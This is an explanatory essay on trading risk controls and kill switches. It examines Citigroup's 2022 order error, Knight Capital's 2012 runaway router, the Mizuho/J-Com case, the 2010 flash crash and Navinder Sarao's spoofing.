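On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London trading firm received a request to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. To hedge part of the exposure, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. Because one unit of the index was worth about $7,684, this created a basket of orders in 349 companies worth $444 billion in total.

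One field on the trader's screen should have displayed the basket's value, which would have revealed the mistake. But the field's price feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus one and the field showed minus 58 million. The trader took this for the expected figure and carried on without checking the other fields, which showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and the rest from soft blocks, which a user can override. The trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. A final window gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's notice traces what happened to the basket:

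| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Passed on after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by the trading system after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

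Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Both regulators say the sales coincided with the fall, but neither estimates how much of it the sales caused.

Two monitoring teams might have intervened. One was covering for colleagues on leave and received 284 alerts about oversized orders. It did not escalate them, and was phoning trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had dropped. The other team's system had filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts, and the team sent its email about the incident 20 minutes after the orders had been cancelled. The trader found the error at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of the long position of about $1.1 billion the trader expected. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10.

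Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, a combined £61.6 million according to the Bank of England. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of the PRA's adviser, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Hard and soft blocks compared

Hard blocks stopped 56 percent of the basket by value and soft blocks stopped none, even though the soft limits were much closer to the size of a normal trade. The soft limits were $50 million for one order, $100 million for a basket, and 30 percent of a stock's average daily volume. The hard limit for one order was $2 billion. The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order.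 So would a hard limit of 95 percent of average daily volume, which the bank applied to orders going directly to the market but not to those going through its algorithms.

The warnings failed partly because there were so many. After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader had explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People who often dismiss a warning for good reason are likely to dismiss it when it matters. The most important warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the total could not be found for lack of market data, so even a careful reader would have learned little from it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's internal auditors had pointed out in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of such warnings were appropriate.

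Firms keep soft blocks because a hard limit low enough to catch most mistakes would also reject large orders that clients want. After the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard basket limit of $4 billion and cut the limit for a single order to $250 million. These limits would have stopped a $444 billion basket. But an order 50 times too large, for $2.9 billion, would pass the basket limit, even though it is twice what the bank sold on 2 May. If it were spread evenly over 349 companies, it would pass the single-order limit too. The new hard limit on average daily volume might catch some of the orders, but for the rest the bank would again depend on someone heeding a warning.

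A firm can require someone other than the person who made the mistake to approve an override. RTS 6 lets a firm override a block only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. A firm could apply the same procedure to its larger soft limits. It could also treat a missing price as a failed check, which would have stopped the whole basket when the system could not calculate the basket's value.

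Hard limits can weaken over time. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that figure from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. Elsewhere in the bank, traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value control without the required approval between January 2020 and February 2021, and 31 of those changes raised the limit. A hard limit that traders can raise themselves gives little more protection than a soft one.

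### How detailed should the rules be?

The Market Access Rule does not cover futures. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed a much more detailed rule called Regulation AT. It would have required specified pre-trade controls at the trading firm, at its clearing broker and at the exchange, along with standards for developing and testing programs. Some firms trading with their own money would have had to register for the first time. The most disputed provision would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect firms' source code without a subpoena. A revised proposal in November 2016 reduced the three layers of controls to two and required the commissioners' approval before staff could demand code.

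Supporters wanted a common minimum standard because a careless firm's errors affect everyone who trades in the same market. They also argued that investigators could not understand a malfunction without seeing the program's code. Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable secret, and that brokers and exchanges already ran effective checks. They also argued that prescribed controls would suit some businesses badly and soon be out of date.

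The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three short principles for exchanges that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to pre-trade risk controls, and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, defended the change by arguing that principles can keep up with technology and that exchanges know their own markets. Rostin Behnam, a commissioner who later became chairman, dissented because he thought the principles required little that exchanges were not already doing.

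The Citigroup case gives each side some support. RTS 6 specifically required maximum order values, but Citigroup's was $2 billion, too high to stop most of the orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) could penalise the missing basket limit under a broad duty to have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits", although no rule mentioned baskets. However, the PRA had been criticising the firm's controls since 2018, and in August 2020 it had written to firms about hard and soft blocks on large trades, yet the gap was still there in 2022. Controls at the exchange would have been a poor substitute, because Citigroup's algorithm split the basket into pieces before any of it reached an exchange.

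A rule could have closed this gap without setting the size of the limit. It would have to require a hard limit at every level where a firm combines orders, including the basket, and bar traders from changing it. An inspector can check both requirements quickly. The case for leaving the size to the firm is much stronger than the case for leaving it these requirements, because the right size depends on the firm's business, provided that someone other than the trading desk reviews the choice.

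## Stopping one system that has gone wrong

When a faulty program's orders pass every check, someone has to cut the program off from the market. A kill switch does this by cancelling its open orders and blocking new ones. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, treats the switch as a last resort and suggests it may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012, had several such controls but lacked an adequate one in the component that failed.

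### What a kill switch does and what it leaves behind

A kill switch relies on a person or another program to notice signs of trouble, such as a fast-growing position, a mounting loss, or more orders leaving a system than its instructions should produce. The switch must then cancel open orders, which could still trade, and block new ones, which a runaway program could keep sending. When a program's orders trade almost as soon as they arrive, there is little to cancel, so the switch works almost entirely by blocking new orders.

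Even a well-built switch has exceptions. CME Group, the large Chicago futures exchange operator, has a switch that blocks new orders in less than a second, but its guide *Kill Switch* says that cancellations may take longer. The switch does not cancel orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. It also leaves in place mass quotes, which are bundles of bids and offers that market makers send in a single message. Market makers have to withdraw those themselves. According to CME Group's *Message Impact*, while the switch is on, the exchange rejects a request to cancel quotes in one instrument but accepts a request to cancel all of them, so a market maker who first learns this during an emergency will lose time.

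A halted firm may be left with only part of a hedge. Suppose a program is meant to buy £20 million of shares and sell index futures of the same value, so that a general fall in the market costs the firm nothing. If the switch trips when the program has bought all the shares but sold only £5 million of futures, the firm has £15 million of unhedged shares, and a 2 percent fall costs it £300,000. Some switches therefore still accept orders that reduce risk, as FIA notes. This works only if the firm has an accurate record of its position, and the fault that made the switch necessary may have corrupted that record.

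### Who holds the switch

The trading firm can stop a faulty system most precisely because it knows which program sent each order. FIA advises firms to build switches that can stop individual trading systems, and to let both the trader and the person responsible for risk use them. The switch may be separate from the trading application, which makes it more likely to work when the application fails.

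A broker can halt a customer's trading when the customer cannot or will not do so. The European Commission requires brokers that give clients direct access to a market to be able to halt those clients' orders. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a tool, built for the EU rules, that can cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm once the user confirms the request. FIA says a customer should not be able to override its broker's switch.

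Exchanges also need a kill switch. Rules in the FCA handbook require a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders and suspend the member's access. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, a trading firm or the firm that clears its trades can activate the switch at Cboe's futures exchange, but only the exchange's trade desk can reset it before the system restarts for the next trading period. This prevents a trader from hastily turning a faulty program back on. An exchange can also act automatically. In a proposal that the SEC (2020) published, the New York Stock Exchange offered to let trading firms and their clearing firms set risk thresholds and choose in advance what the exchange would do if the trading firm crossed one.

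Cancellation on disconnection withdraws a firm's orders when the firm loses contact with the exchange and can no longer manage them. The firm's and the exchange's computers send each other regular "heartbeat" messages to show that the connection is working. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* sets the trigger at two heartbeat intervals without any message, and the shortest interval is five seconds, so orders can stay exposed for at least ten seconds. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* excludes orders meant to last beyond the day. FIA wants the service to be optional because a brief network fault could otherwise cancel orders that a firm needs.

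| Control | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm's switch | One program or the whole firm, on every market it uses | Staff may hesitate, or the same fault may disable the switch |
| Broker's switch | A customer's orders sent through that broker | It misses orders sent through other brokers |
| Exchange's switch | A firm's orders on that exchange, even if the firm's own systems are down | It misses orders on other exchanges |
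| Cancellation on disconnection | Orders from a connection that has failed | It does nothing while a faulty program stays connected |

Disconnecting a firm does not replace any of these measures. CME's staff may close the connection of a firm that is disrupting the market, but according to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, the firm's existing orders stay active unless it has enabled cancellation on disconnection.

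### The European duty

The EU's RTS 6 requires a kill function that can withdraw the orders of individual traders, trading desks and clients, and compliance staff must always be able to contact someone who can use it. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine switches with procedures instead of building a single button for every system, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset.

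The RTS 6 article on kill functions concerns cancelling orders. On its own, it would let a firm rely on a person to trigger the cancellation, and it would do little about a program whose orders trade on arrival. A firm that complied only with this article would still be exposed to the kind of failure that Knight Capital suffered on the morning of 1 August 2012. Other parts of RTS 6 require firms to automatically block or cancel orders that could breach their own risk thresholds, and to automatically cap repeated executions.

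### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything restarted it.

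In July 2012 Knight updated the router to handle a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code so the flag would start only the new function. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

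From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally review them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

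In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Exchanges later cancelled some trades, but Knight had to honor the rest.

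The unwanted shares collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million. The faulty trading broke that limit almost at once, and the final position was more than 3,000 times the limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. One of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss, so Knight already knew how to build such a stop.

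Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened. The screen generated no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them to recognise a breach. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

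Knight had no procedure for this kind of incident. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code was still there, so incoming orders began to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a normal response to a failed update, but in this case the previous version contained the fault. If the team had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess about the cause would only have delayed the repair.

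Knight had received a similar warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders unchecked. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million after the much larger failure to settle the first case under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had lost in that failure.

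### What an earlier stop might have saved

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. If the losses accumulated evenly, an earlier stop would have had these results:

| Trading stopped after | Loss | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9m | $459m |
| 1 minute | $10m | $450m |
| 5 minutes | $51m | $409m |
| 15 minutes | $153m | $307m |
| 45 minutes | $460m | – |

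The losses probably did not build up at a steady rate. The attempted repair brought more faulty servers into action partway through, and a large position usually costs more per share to sell off than a small one. Both would make losses in the early minutes smaller than average, so an early stop would save even more. But trading is often heaviest just after the opening, which would have the opposite effect.

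An automatic stop at the account's own $2 million limit would have acted much sooner than any person. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted position, so a $2 million position would have cost it around $140,000. A limit that low might have stopped the router needlessly on ordinary days, since the account also held positions from other sources. But the account would have reached even a $50 million limit in about 20 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $3.5 million.

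Senior staff at Knight saw the position at the opening, and the firm spent most of the 45-minute delay working out what was happening and what to do about it. At Citigroup in 2022, most of the delay came before the trader found the mistake, so a louder alarm would have helped Citigroup more than Knight.

### Mizuho and the order that would not cancel

On 8 December 2005, a customer of Mizuho Securities, a Japanese brokerage, wanted to sell one share of J-Com, a company newly listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, for ¥610,000. A Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, and dismissed a price warning by pressing Enter twice. Only 14,500 J-Com shares existed. Mizuho found the mistake and tried to cancel the order within 90 seconds.

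SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a paper from a Japanese seminar on software law, uses the court's findings to describe what happened next. The employee entered the order at 9:27:56, and a colleague sent the cancellation at 9:29:21. By then only 1,822 shares had been bought. The exchange's system nevertheless treated the order as fully executed and left it in the market. It sent Mizuho a contradictory reply, which reported that the entire order had traded but gave the quantity traded as 1,822.

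Fujitsu, which built the system, had introduced the fault in 2000 while correcting another one. When an order was priced outside the day's permitted range, as this one was, the system stored a marker showing that part of the order might still be waiting. It erased the marker after the first round of matching. When a cancellation arrived later, the program found no marker and stopped searching for the order.

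The exchange's staff had spotted the order at about 9:28. They telephoned Mizuho, at first giving the wrong code for the stock, and then waited for the firm to cancel. By 9:31:29 investors had bought more J-Com shares than existed, and by 9:33:25 three times as many. When one employee suggested halting trading in the stock, others worried about depriving investors of the chance to trade. A halt also needed an executive's approval. At about 9:34 a manager inclined to seek approval went to see whether colleagues were preparing for a halt, but returned to his office without giving an instruction.

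Mizuho then tried to remove the order by buying the shares itself. Its trading system had let through a sale of 42 times the company's shares, but it rejected the large purchase for exceeding an order limit. Staff switched to a terminal without that limit, and the order disappeared at 9:37:17. Seconds later the exchange's manager took over a phone call to tell Mizuho that trading would stop, and learned that the order was already gone.

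Mizuho had bought back most of the shares itself but had sold 142,311 to others, almost ten times the number in existence. It paid ¥912,000 a share to close the position, according to Euromoney's *Japan*, and its trading loss was about ¥40.7 billion. At the same average loss per share, the 1,822 shares sold before the cancellation would have cost it only about ¥0.5 billion.

Mizuho sued the exchange for about ¥41.5 billion. Under its rules, the exchange did not have to compensate members for losses unless it had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho ¥10.7 billion plus interest, as Tokyo Stock Exchange Group's *訴訟の判決について* (2009) records. Mizuho appealed, and in 2013 the Tokyo High Court found that the exchange had failed to provide a working cancellation system. The court did not consider this gross negligence, because expert witnesses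 disagreed about how easily Fujitsu could have avoided or discovered the fault. It did find gross negligence in the exchange's failure to halt trading by 9:35, since by then the staff could easily see that something was wrong and had the means to halt trading. The court put the loss after 9:35 at about ¥15.0 billion and deducted 30 percent for Mizuho's own carelessness, which left about ¥10.5 billion.

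The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in September 2015, and Mizuho Securities expressed regret at the outcome in *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015). JPX's *子会社に対する訴訟の判決確定に関するお知らせ* (2015), a notice from the exchange's parent company, puts the final award at about ¥12.8 billion including interest. Almost ten years after the error, Mizuho recovered less than a third of its claim.

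In *システム開発・運用と重過失*, a commentary on the High Court's judgment, law professor Yanaga (弥永, 2013) finds the reasoning careful on the whole but objects to the 30 percent deduction. He argues by analogy that a hospital that injures a patient through malpractice cannot pay less just because the patient caused the original accident. He also doubts that the exchange should escape blame for inadequate testing if mistaken orders like Mizuho's are fairly common. Under the judgment, a firm may still bear most of the loss if an exchange's cancellation software fails. CME offers its risk management services only on a best-efforts basis.

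### Why a person may be too slow

FIA recommends using a kill switch only after a "qualitative decision" that other measures have failed or are not feasible. That is reasonable for a switch that shuts down an entire firm, but too slow for stopping a single faulty program. At Knight's average rate of loss, each minute of deliberation cost $10 million. In both the Knight and Mizuho cases, people saw the problem almost immediately but waited to act. Knight's staff wanted to find the cause first, while the exchange's staff expected Mizuho to solve the problem and hesitated over the cost of a halt. Seeing the problem sooner would not have removed these reasons for waiting.

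A firm should therefore set a limit on position, loss or repeated executions beforehand and have a program stop the system at that limit. People can then investigate without the losses growing, and a designated person can decide when to restart. The firm still needs a manual switch for failures that no limit covers. Its written instructions should tell staff to stop the system before trying to repair it, and should name people who can stop it without asking permission.

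The automatic stop has to come after the last component that can create or multiply orders. Most of Knight's checks came before the router, where the 212 customer orders looked normal. The SEC pointed out that comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault. The stop should also calculate the firm's position from the exchanges' trade reports, because a faulty program's count may be wrong.

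A firm needs a second way to cancel its orders in case its usual connection fails, and FIA wants exchanges to provide one that is independent of the trading system. But a second connection would not have helped Mizuho, because the fault was in how the exchange processed cancellations. A firm therefore has to confirm that its orders have been cancelled, and needs a prepared alternative if they have not, such as an agreed procedure for asking the exchange to halt the stock. Tests should include unusual combinations of conditions as well as heavy traffic. RTS 6 requires firms to check every year that their kill function can withstand increased order flows or market stress. That check might reveal a lagging screen like Knight's, but it might miss a fault like the one in Tokyo, which appeared only when several unusual conditions coincided.

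### When stopping does harm

A sudden shutdown can leave a firm only partly hedged, strand customers' orders, or remove a market maker on whose quotes others depend. The Tokyo staff who hesitated to halt trading in J-Com were right that a halt has drawbacks, but they should have compared those drawbacks with the effects of waiting. The order was for 42 times as many shares as the company had, so it could never have settled normally, and waiting only increased the number of sales that somebody would have to unwind.

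Much of the harm from a shutdown comes from stopping more than necessary. Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares, of which the faulty router handled only about 1 percentage point. Stopping the router would have delayed some customers' orders but left most of the firm's business running. A firm can plan to stop one program first, and then a desk or the whole firm only if that fails. ESMA's guidance on the kill function likewise calls for gradual procedures that limit disorder.

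Firms need a separate plan for the positions a stopped system leaves behind. RTS 6 requires them to have other arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. In the earlier example, a separate system or a trader could sell the missing £15 million of futures after the switch blocked the faulty program. The faulty program should not do this itself, even if its orders appear to reduce risk.

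These precautions work best when one firm fails and the rest of the market is healthy. If prices fall sharply and many market makers reach their loss limits at once, each firm's switch may protect that firm while their combined withdrawal removes the liquidity that everyone else needs.

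## Flash crashes and what investigators could establish

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Many firms' automatic stops tripped at about the same time during the crash. Investigators found no evidence of a typing error like Mizuho's, and the program they later blamed had followed its instructions.

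### From 2:32 to 3:08

The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC reconstructed the day in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. Their account focuses on the E-mini S&P 500 future, a CME contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect against a fall. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

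The market was already weak because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5 percent. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
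| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent. High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts. The price falls another 1.7 percent, and waiting buy orders shrink to about $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise. |
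| From about 2:45 | Many firms' programs stop trading individual shares, and some shares trade at a penny or at $100,000. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

The staff did not name the fund company, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 percent of those traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. It made that sale using a mix of manual orders and several programs based on price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

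### How the selling fed on itself

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Together they seldom hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts, so they began to sell when they had accumulated about 3,300. Many of the firms that bought from them were also high-frequency traders that wanted to resell, so the same contracts passed rapidly between them. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holding.

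The selling program responded to this extra volume by selling faster. A simplified formula shows the effect:

*next minute's sale = 9% × (V + k × this minute's sale)*.

Here *V* is the volume of trading unrelated to the program, and *k* is the number of times each contract it sells changes hands before a long-term buyer keeps it. Suppose *V* is 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. They settle at about 1,640 if each contract changes hands five times, and at 9,000 if it changes hands ten times. If *k* is above about eleven, sales grow without limit, which can happen even if long-term investors want to buy no more contracts than in the first case.

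The real program made less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the lowest price, according to CME Group (2010), so its selling did not escalate like this. A program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume climbs quickly. The rest of the decline happened because the falling price drove other buyers away.

Arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell in another when related prices diverge, spread the fall to the share market by buying E-minis and selling shares. Market makers' programs there paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and people at those firms had to decide whether to resume. They wondered whether the price data were wrong, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a hedge. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many resumed with worse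 prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

Meanwhile, customers' orders to sell at any price kept arriving. Some could be filled only by "stub quotes", token bids as low as a penny that market makers post to meet their duty to keep quoting. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades that evening. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

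### Every program within its limits

Each group of programs did roughly what its designers intended:

| Program | Its rule | Its effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| The fund company's seller | Sell 9 percent of recent volume | It sold faster as volume rose, even though the price was falling. |
| High-frequency traders | Keep holdings small | They resold what they had bought and inflated the volume. |
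| Arbitrageurs | Buy the cheaper of two related products and sell the dearer | They spread the fall from futures to shares. |
| Market makers in shares | Pause after an extreme price move | They removed most of the buyers from some shares. |

CME said its checks worked as designed. The seller's individual orders were small, and their total was a plausible hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. The high-frequency traders kept their holdings within their usual range. A supervisor who examined any one of these firms at 2:40 would probably have found that it had broken no limits.

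The fund company could still have been more careful. Its sale was worth more than all the buy orders waiting in the E-mini at 2:30, and a price limit would have slowed the program as the market fell. But the company could not know how many high-frequency traders would resell at once, or at what price the market makers' programs would pause. Even CME, which could see every order in its own market, had no access to the rules inside the programs that sent them.

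### The five-second pause

CME's pause, called Stop Logic, guards against chains of stop orders. A stop order to sell becomes active when the price falls to a set level. If many are waiting just below the current price, each sale can push the price down far enough to activate the next. Stop Logic pauses trading if the stop orders that a trade would activate could move the E-mini by more than six index points. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction that starts the trading day.

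Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, testified to the US Senate that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes, a gain of almost 4 percent. The staffs of the two agencies concluded that selling pressure had eased during the five-second pause and buyers had returned. If they were right, the pause gave programs enough time to adjust their orders, though hardly enough for a person to understand what had happened.

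Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause alone ended the crash. They compared the E-mini with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. Orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange normally responded to a change in the E-mini's price within about eight milliseconds, but the researchers found no such response in the eight minutes after the pause. For about three minutes, traders paid a premium for SPY that reached five index points or more, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally have closed at once. The researchers suspect that too many arbitrageurs had reached their own risk limits.

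Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of SPY trades were reaching the market later and later during the fall. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the agencies' staffs did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash. The pause and the labels came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects using one afternoon's data. CME's system had paused the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008, but never during a fall quite like this one.

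### The case against the large seller

Within 12 days, the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They could offer only working hypotheses because they had to reconstruct millions of trades in thousands of products, and although trading took microseconds, data collection was "neither standardized nor fully automated". But they had already noticed an account that only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and made up about 9 percent of the volume.

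The final report followed on 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The final report treated the sale as the trigger for the crash in an already fragile market. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took it to show that there was "no one culprit", but most of the public argument was about the seller.

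CME objected the next day that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and that the company sold more than half of them while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but its figures are compatible with the staff's. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold most of the rest during the recovery. Prices rose despite this selling, which suggests that the program's sales alone did not determine the price.

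The objection about volume is weaker, because the program's share of the volume greatly understates its importance. Most of the volume came from firms passing contracts among themselves without meaning to keep them. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were net sellers sold a net total of just over 80,000 contracts, while net buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were about two-fifths of the net selling and more than the gap between the two totals. Removing them would not necessarily have balanced the market, since some investors bought only because the price had fallen.

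Researchers at first disagreed about how the company had sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a data firm, argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, used data from the seller and found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. They suggest that the crash deepened when arbitrage between markets broke down. The seller then depended on buyers in the E-mini market alone, which made the sale extremely expensive.

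### What the audit trail showed

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and whether they kept what they bought. They classified sixteen very active accounts that traded all day but held little as high-frequency traders, and less active accounts with the same pattern as market makers. They assigned accounts to these two groups using only data from the three days before the crash, so unusual behavior on the day of the crash could not change an account's category.

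Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell, so they could pass its contracts along but not absorb them. The researchers then tested whether the relationship between each group's holdings and price changes shifted during the fall. It shifted for the market makers but not significantly for the high-frequency traders, who traded much as they had on the previous three days.

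This makes it hard to blame the crash on a sudden change in high-frequency traders' behaviour, but it does not show that their normal behaviour was harmless. On ordinary days, these firms made about 34 percent of the purchases that took a waiting offer, but 58 percent of the last hundred contracts bought before the best offer rose. They were quick to take the remaining orders at a price that was about to disappear. In a falling market, the same behaviour uses up the last bids. The researchers do not claim to have measured cause and effect, because prices and the firms' holdings influence each other.

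Their study is not an independent check on the agencies' account either, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the final report drew partly on an early version of their analysis. Their records also leave out orders that never traded, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from them about a trader who placed huge orders intending to cancel them.

### What Sarao's orders can explain

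Navinder Sarao was such a trader, working from London. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016), US prosecutors charged him in February 2015 over conduct related to the crash. British police arrested him that year, and he fought extradition through several appeals. On 9 November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one count of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them. A judge sentenced him in 2020.

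His main program placed four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, at least three or four price steps above the best offer. It moved the orders as the price moved, so other traders saw a heavy supply that almost never traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that on 6 May he ran the program for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes in total. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders in the book. He agreed to pay a penalty of $25.7 million and give up $12.9 million in gains.

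Sarao admitted manipulating the price that day and contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The link between the imbalance and the crash relies on the agencies' preliminary report of 2010. The court order cites that report as noting that the imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity. Sarao settled, so no trial tested that link.

The timing weakens the claim that Sarao's orders caused the crash. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., a minute before the steepest part of the fall. They could have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, but they were no longer in the order book when liquidity collapsed.

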